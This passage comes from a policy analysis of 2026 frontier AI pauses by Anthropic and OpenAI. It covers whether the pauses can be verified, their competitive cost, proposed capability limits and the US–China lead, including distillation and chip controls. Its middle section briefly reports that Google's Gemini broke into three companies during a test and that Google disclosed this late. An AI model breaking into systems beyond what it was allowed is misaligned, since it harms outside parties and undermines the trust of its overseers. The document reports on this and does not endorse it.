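However, Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks of progress. In a note reported in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that smaller internal research was continuing and would make up for some of the delay. Anthropic's current models also remain available, according to Rojas' *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

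The hold on general releases affects customers sooner. It lasts until Anthropic gets better at flagging misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei writing of "costly delays." But the company had released updated Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, after deciding on the pretraining delay.

Anthropic is also moving staff. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that make models more capable. More than 100 others are following, including some senior team leaders. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argued that transfers like these make the decision more than a delay. They could slow Anthropic for longer than six weeks if the staff stay in their new jobs. However, Amodei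 presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

One of these steps limits AI-assisted research. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to make future models more capable, though it can use it for safety work.

On METR's central estimate, the delay offsets only a small part of the acceleration at Anthropic that worries Amodei. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites METR's estimate that the company is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic could stop completely for six weeks and still make almost 1.8 times as much progress over the year as it did before. METR's range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times,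 and covers only tasks of this kind.

### Can outsiders check the delay?

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical Tech Trenches blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, but outsiders cannot tell how strictly it applies that standard.

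The best evidence that Anthropic changed its plans is its stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October, more than a month before the essay. In it, the company said it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month." Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic made some change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

According to the prospectus, the delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and a competitor who steals them gets the model without training it. The delay was therefore partly meant to protect Anthropic's lead. A company that fears its rivals may have good reason to wait if they could otherwise steal the finished model.

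The essay's timing raised suspicion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, and the essay appeared 11 days later. Tech Trenches argues that the industry's safety alarms keep coinciding with product launches and fundraising, though it admits it cannot prove anyone planned this. The earlier disclosure makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay after listing, but doesn't explain why Amodei chose that week to publicize it.

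The companies may have had other motives for the summer pauses too. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists several that cynics might suggest, including shutting out competitors, controlling spending before a stock market listing, and coping with a shortage of computing power. Siegler also thinks the companies may dislike what they are seeing in their most advanced models.

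### Whether rivals gained

Competitors released models during OpenAI's two-week pause in one kind of training in August, but they did not visibly overtake it. Hindustan Times reported that Meta launched an open model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August. Two days later, according to 9to5Mac, Musk's company released Grok 4.6 and claimed that it matched two models already out, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. After OpenAI's Astra appeared in September, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, placed it level with Fable 5.1 at the top of its index.

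OpenAI did fall behind on that index in September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's incident, and by the end of the month Artificial Analysis ranked it first. The pause cannot have caused this, because Anthropic must have trained the model before it began.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra more likely helped rivals. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, when Google began releasing its Gemini 4 models. Freedom Bunker reports Google's claim that the last of these, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. GPT-6.1 Astra might have kept Google out of first place, but nobody can tell without knowing how it would have scored.

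In an earlier delay, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Tech Trenches reports. He has a reason to emphasize Anthropic's sacrifices, but the claim is plausible because the delay lasted four months and competitors were only a few months behind. Anthropic was back at the top of the rankings by September, so the loss did not last.

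There is little sign that OpenAI lost revenue. The Business Times reported a run rate above $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September. Growth that fast in six weeks is hard to believe, and the two figures may not measure the same thing, but neither suggests that customers were leaving. Customers had little reason to leave, since the September pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service for developers.

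OpenAI nevertheless says the September pause came at "a real competitive cost." It probably lost research time, which might affect its next models more than its current sales.

The competitive harm to Anthropic from its pretraining delay will take even longer to appear, because a model needs further training and testing between pretraining and release. Rankings and revenue in December 2026 therefore cannot show that harm, and later figures will also reflect many other decisions.

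Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, but this is poor evidence that investors thought the pretraining delay harmless. They could have read about the delay in the prospectus a month before. The index company MSCI was also adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy it.

### Whether rivals slowed down too

In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back some of their work. Siegler compared this to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. Their pauses overlapped mainly because both had found similar faults in their own systems, which is weaker evidence of cooperation than if one had stopped because the other did.

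On 15 September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta had also delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, and implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, each company can slow down when it finds a problem. The pauses of 2026 partly support this view, since companies did stop without waiting for everyone else.

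But this approach depends on every company taking its own warnings seriously, and companies respond to them differently. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this in September only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google then released the Gemini 4 series. It may have changed its internal procedures without saying so. But in September, Google executive Logan Kilpatrick said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement," the development that makes Amodei want to slow the industry down.

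Zuckerberg's argument is also more convincing for short delays than for long ones. OpenAI's training pauses lasted days or weeks, and Anthropic's pretraining delay may end after six weeks. Amodei thinks the industry needs an extra year or two. A company willing to wait two weeks while it repairs a known fault may not be willing to wait a year for research with uncertain results.

The heads of Microsoft and Amazon said publicly that they were comfortable with other companies leading at the frontier, but this is not a slowdown for safety. Siegler notes that both companies are large investors in OpenAI and Anthropic and still have teams trying to build frontier models.

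Amodei expects competitors to copy safety practices for a different reason, which is that responsible practices attract good employees. He calls this a "Race to the Top." He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become more interested in that practice. If a pause attracts researchers this way, the company that pauses could regain some of the advantage it gives up.

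He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging competitors to race toward superintelligence as well as better safety, and considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low. The effect on recruitment may be real, but it has not led another company to match Anthropic's six-week delay.

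### The statements of 30 November

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how intelligent a superintelligence may become relative to people, and said these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their reasoning that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can monitor what the model is doing.

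OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. To make its own progress more visible, it promised to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such figures could help companies see whether a competitor is slowing down. But they would be self-reported, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that they are hard to compare because companies calculate perplexity differently.

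Altman and Brockman wanted shared standards because without them a cautious company would fall behind careless ones. They did not say what would happen to a company that broke the standards, or what role the government should have.

Amodei wants the limits written into law. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," and Diario TI reports that he argued a single company refusing to comply could endanger the public. Under his proposal, companies would assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but would have an expert agency set the thresholds.

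In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls that essay a step in the right direction but thinks a domestic slowdown would be far too short. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI may develop, he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead allows. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

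A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which leaked in October, was much weaker than Amodei's proposal. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A court could not have ordered a precautionary delay like the one Anthropic had chosen for itself, because by Amodei's account there was no imminent danger. Anthropic later said it would revise the bill's section on overriding state laws.

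## Estimates of what a US slowdown would cost against China

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned in June 2026 that the United States could lose the race with China if it set up "an FDA for AI," a regulator that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes his reason: "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." He had drawn the same conclusion a year earlier, when he put the lead at only three to six months, according to Alper (2025) in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*.

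Most measurements put the US lead near the low end of his 2026 range. A month's delay in the United States would not necessarily shorten that lead by a full month, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and might slow down too.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the US lead by taking a strong Chinese model and finding how much earlier an American model did equally well. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model with the top score since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

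Release dates account for some of that range. Four leading Chinese models released between July and December 2025 all scored about 145, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed in April. The gap, measured from o3's release, grew by about four months over that period, although the Chinese companies were probably improving unreleased models throughout.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to match today's best American model. A government deciding whether to slow down needs the forward-looking gap, which it can only forecast. ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* cites a think tank's forecast that a Chinese model will match Anthropic's Mythos in February 2027. That would be about a year after Anthropic began holding Mythos back and about eight months after it stopped.

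Other estimates use different tests and different pairs of models. Many compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the UK AI Security Institute's estimate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* covers a joint US–UK government assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The last two rows of the table come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

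| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4.4 |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models | 4 to 7 |
| US and UK governments, 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, in cyber abilities | About 6 |
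| Epoch AI, late 2026 | Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | A projection after new limits on China | Up to 9 |

The figures of about four months compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they measure the American lead only indirectly, because some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed. They also cover a period in which China seemed to be catching up. The UK institute had estimated a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Mozilla calculated that the length of task open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would have caught up within about 11 months. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

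By November the gap seemed to be widening again. In September, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index. Two months later Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. The measured gap grew partly because Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

Other rankings show hardly any American lead. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached first place on the Arena leaderboard for coding. Stanford's AI Index suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

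All of these comparisons date a model from its public release. In a December 2026 analysis of what pacing would do to the Chinese industry, ChinaTalk argues that this understates the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to account for the difference. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is a public lead of six to seven months and an actual lead of perhaps eight or nine.

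### How Chinese companies learn from American models

Chinese companies make some of their progress by closely following American ones, which ChinaTalk calls "drafting," after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. They can read published research, adopt techniques that American companies have already proved, and buy the same training data months later at a fraction of the price. They can also steal secrets or the models themselves.

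Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, has received the most attention. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models; the dispute is over training on a competitor's model without permission. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies spend more than half of their computing power on work related to reinforcement learning because they have no stronger model to copy. A follower can instead train its own model on a finished American model's answers and working. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

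Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that Anthropic had found three Chinese companies using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that it judged to be distillation. By September, Anthropic reported that five companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. These counts come from a company that competes with the ones it accuses, and they don't show how much the resulting models improved.

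Researchers disagree about that improvement. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reviews what the three companies used Claude for and finds the impact "very mixed." Beren (2026), who works at an AI company that also distills, argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that the copied data mostly gives a model its starting point, and that the large gains come from later reinforcement learning. He thinks Chinese experts could write equivalent data, though it would cost much more. If he is right, cutting off distillation would make Chinese models more expensive but not hold them back for long.

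Copying also has a limit. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways a company with less computing power can catch up: finding better algorithms and data faster than its rivals, replicating their innovations, and training on their models' output, known as distillation. Only the first could take it directly past the frontier. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. One reported reason was that copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap, and another was to avoid trouble with the White House.

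### ChinaTalk's estimate

ChinaTalk's central claim is that China is about 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not fast-follow. The calculation uses work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank:

1. The top American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
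2. Judging by how models have improved with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a lead close to the one Epoch measures.

A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Recovering half the gap is therefore like gaining two doublings, or four times as many chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* makes this comparison.

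The compute ratio is the most important assumption, and estimates of it vary. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a ratio of five. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would give a lead of only about 7.5 months, which is almost the whole measured lead, so distillation could have recovered very little. The two ratios may not count the same chips, since one compares leading companies and the other compares countries.

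ChinaTalk's adjustment for unreleased models puts the real gap at nearly nine months. If that is right and compute alone would produce a 13-month gap, fast-following has recovered about four months, less than a third. IFP's estimate of 6.5 months does not depend on the measured lead, but ChinaTalk concedes that there is little evidence for it.

The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that distillation explains why Chinese models have stayed a steady few months behind American ones. The steady lag is weak evidence for this, because the lag would also stay constant if the two countries' computing power grew at the same rate.

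ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American restraint. One limits what companies can use to develop models, for example by capping compute or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. By IFP's figures, if American companies gave up half their compute, the lead from compute would fall from 13 months to about 10. If China still made up half of that lead, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to about 4.9. The effect of a cap on automated research is harder to estimate in months because nobody knows how much such research will speed up progress.

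Ordinary safety rules would use far less compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests they might reduce the American advantage by 1 or 2 percent. At 3.25 months per doubling, a 2 percent loss equals about three days.

The other kind of restraint delays releases while development continues. If American companies held back each model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less progress to copy, so the real gap might stay the same or widen. The publicly measured gap would shrink at first, because Chinese releases would be compared with older American ones, and politicians might conclude that the United States was losing. ChinaTalk points out that this isn't pacing, since the companies' internal models would improve as fast as before. American companies would lose some sales, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

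### What six weeks and six months would cost

If every American company stopped making progress for $D$ months while China carried on as before, and China's pace did not depend on American models at all, a 6.5-month American lead would fall to $6.5 - D$ months. A six-week stop (about 1.4 months) would use up about a fifth of the lead, and a six-month stop would leave about two weeks.

If fast-following recovers a share $k$ of the lead $B$ that compute alone would give, the lead after the stop is

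$$(1-k)(B-D).$$

With IFP's values of $B = 13$ and $k = 0.5$, each month of delay shortens the US lead by half a month. The six-week stop then reduces the lead by about a tenth, and the six-month stop leaves a lead of 3.5 months. The table gives the share of the lead lost for other starting points.

| Starting lead | Six weeks, China's pace unchanged | Six weeks, half the cost | Six months, China's pace unchanged | Six months, half the cost |
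|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 35% | 17% | All of it; China leads by 2 months | 75% |
| 6.5 months | 21% | 11% | 92% | 46% |
| 9 months | 15% | 8% | 67% | 33% |

The lower estimate of the lead lost is probably too optimistic for a short stop. When the stop began, Chinese companies would still have several months' worth of better American models to learn from, so they would slow down only as they caught up. Fast-following might also reduce the gap by a fixed number of months rather than a fixed share, in which case each month of delay would shorten the US lead by a full month. That reduction would have to shrink eventually, because a company that has caught up has nothing left to copy.

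The extra year or two that Amodei wants would put the US lead at much greater risk. A complete stop of one year would put China 5.5 months ahead if its pace did not change, or leave the United States half a month ahead using IFP's values. A two-year stop would lose the lead under either assumption. A year of development at half speed would reduce the lead by as much as a six-month stop. A delay at one company, such as Anthropic's, reduces the country's lead even less because other companies keep going.

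None of these figures is a value for $d$ in the test for rival advantage, because the US would still be ahead of China if its lead fell from 6.5 months to about five.

### The case that every month counts

The best argument for Sacks's view is that AI may soon speed up AI research so much that a short lead becomes a long one. If American companies doubled their pace and Chinese ones did not, the United States would gain an extra month of progress every month. China could gain ground in the same way if it sped up first, so a few months might decide which country pulls away. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent acceleration gives this concern some empirical support, but the same acceleration is one of Amodei's reasons for slowing down. Even if China had an equally good model, limited computing power would restrict how many copies it could run as AI researchers.

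The lead also depends on chip controls that Washington could loosen. 80,000 Hours estimates that American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, including more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. Smugglers have brought in others under false labels. The largest channel is renting chips abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with training data in their suitcases because sending it over the internet could have taken months. In January 2026, the United States approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, though Beijing told its companies to hold off on buying it.

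By IFP's figures, doubling China's computing power relative to America's would reduce the US lead by as much as if America stopped completely for 3.25 months. Anyone who thinks every month counts should therefore care about chip sales at least as much as about safety rules. While in the White House, Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales.

Theft and publication would continue during a pause. A thief who took the weights of the best American model could wipe out the lead at once, however fast either country was progressing. Distillation is also hard to block. ChinaTalk reports that resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and that some also sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. American companies now hide their models' reasoning, but researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question,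 an answer and a short summary. Customers who use the models for coding can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs.

Chinese chips are also improving. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes a Huawei network for linking chips that is less than half as fast as Nvidia's, though far closer than before. Memory is another obstacle, since only about 16 percent of the AI chips Huawei has designed this year use Chinese-made memory, according to 80,000 Hours. The AI Futures Project expects the gap between the two countries to stay about the same, partly because Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 and paid around 60 percent more for their compute than they would have without sanctions.

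Together, these arguments make a long unilateral stop look dangerous, but most of them are about factors other than the stop itself. A six-week delay would matter much less than a stolen model or a large relaxation of export controls.

### Chinese delays in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, American companies and the US government restricted both distillation and rented compute. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says the rate at which its testers recovered hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licenses for foreign data centers that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas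 computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Chinese models soon seemed to be behind schedule. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* carries a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5. One source blamed the delay partly on the safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute. That could delay its next flagship model, Kimi K4, from the beginning of 2027 to around the middle of the year.

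A six-month delay would be nearly as long as the measured lead, so for Moonshot, the new limits could cancel out the effect of a long American pause. But that delay is a forecast for one company. The GLM-5.5 delay had already happened, but the compute rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported the delay, so the rule can hardly have been the main cause. Large models also run late for ordinary reasons, and GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as the model behind Zhipu's previous release. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation.

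The effect will also differ between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, said Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centers, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its chips. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, DeepSeek or Zhipu could keep China close to the frontier even while Moonshot falls behind.

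### Misjudging a rival

American leaders have misjudged a rival's technical progress before. After German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and their fear helped to start the American bomb program. But in 1942, German officials decided against an industrial effort to build one, and the work stayed small. An American scientific mission called Alsos learned this in November 1944 from a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project soon afterward, having learned that Germany had no bomb program. Nearly everyone else kept working on the project, even though the estimate that had helped to justify it had been corrected.

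The missile gap followed a similar course. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence estimated that it could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed Soviet lead in 1960. The first successful Corona spy satellite returned photographs in August of that year. By September 1961, the official US estimate was that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers. The United States was well ahead, but it had already committed itself to a large missile build-up.

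American intelligence has also underestimated a rival that was copying American work. In early 1949, it thought the Soviet Union would most likely test an atomic bomb in 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Soviet scientists had copied the American plutonium design with the help of spies.

It took captured papers to correct the estimates of the German bomb, and satellite photographs to correct those of the missile gap. Outsiders can check Chinese AI more easily, because many of the best models are free to download and test. After DeepSeek released a strong, apparently cheap model in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and many people concluded that China had caught up, but later tests showed that it had not. Unreleased models and the amount of computing power behind them are harder to observe.

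*America and China Are Racing to Different AI Futures* (2025), an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention, argues that China puts more effort into practical uses in manufacturing and healthcare than into artificial general intelligence. If so, the United States could be wrong about the race, as it was about Germany. But China could later shift toward artificial general intelligence, using the same chips and researchers.

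### Talks with China and what a joint slowdown would require

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi first agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September, the White House named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the next exchange would occur by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China named them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise nearly the same. They say the two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. It is unclear whether the November exchange took place.

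Neither statement mentions slowing down, and even the incident channel needs work that neither country has finished. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo says both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other, for example when an AI agent breaks into computers in either country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that current relations allow.

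The Chinese government could slow its AI companies down. The China specialist Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that in 2023 some of them held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and processed the first approvals. Those rules mostly concerned political content, so the delay does not show that the government would slow AI companies for safety.

A joint slowdown would require each country to know how many advanced chips the other has, where its large data centers are, and whether they are training new models or running existing ones. Chip sales, power use and satellite images can help with the first two. Training is harder to detect from outside, so inspectors would need access to the building or to records produced by the chips. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that the US government coordinate the construction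 of a fully verifiable data center, fund research on verification, and develop ways for intelligence agencies to monitor computing power without the other side's cooperation. Most of these methods are therefore still being researched.

American export policy also affects how well the United States can monitor Chinese AI training. When Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Norway, the data center's owner and the host government can find out who is using them, and the new license rule should give Washington some of that information. If the rule pushes Chinese companies onto Huawei chips at home, it will slow them but also make their training harder to monitor.

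Because of its lead, the United States could tolerate some undetected cheating. If China secretly kept training during a joint stop, it would gain at most about a month for each month that the United States failed to notice. With a lead of 6.5 months, the United States could take two or three months to detect the violation and still be ahead when it resumed training. China has no such margin, so it would have reason to demand closer inspection of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google than the United States would need in return. Those companies also have the most valuable secrets to protect.
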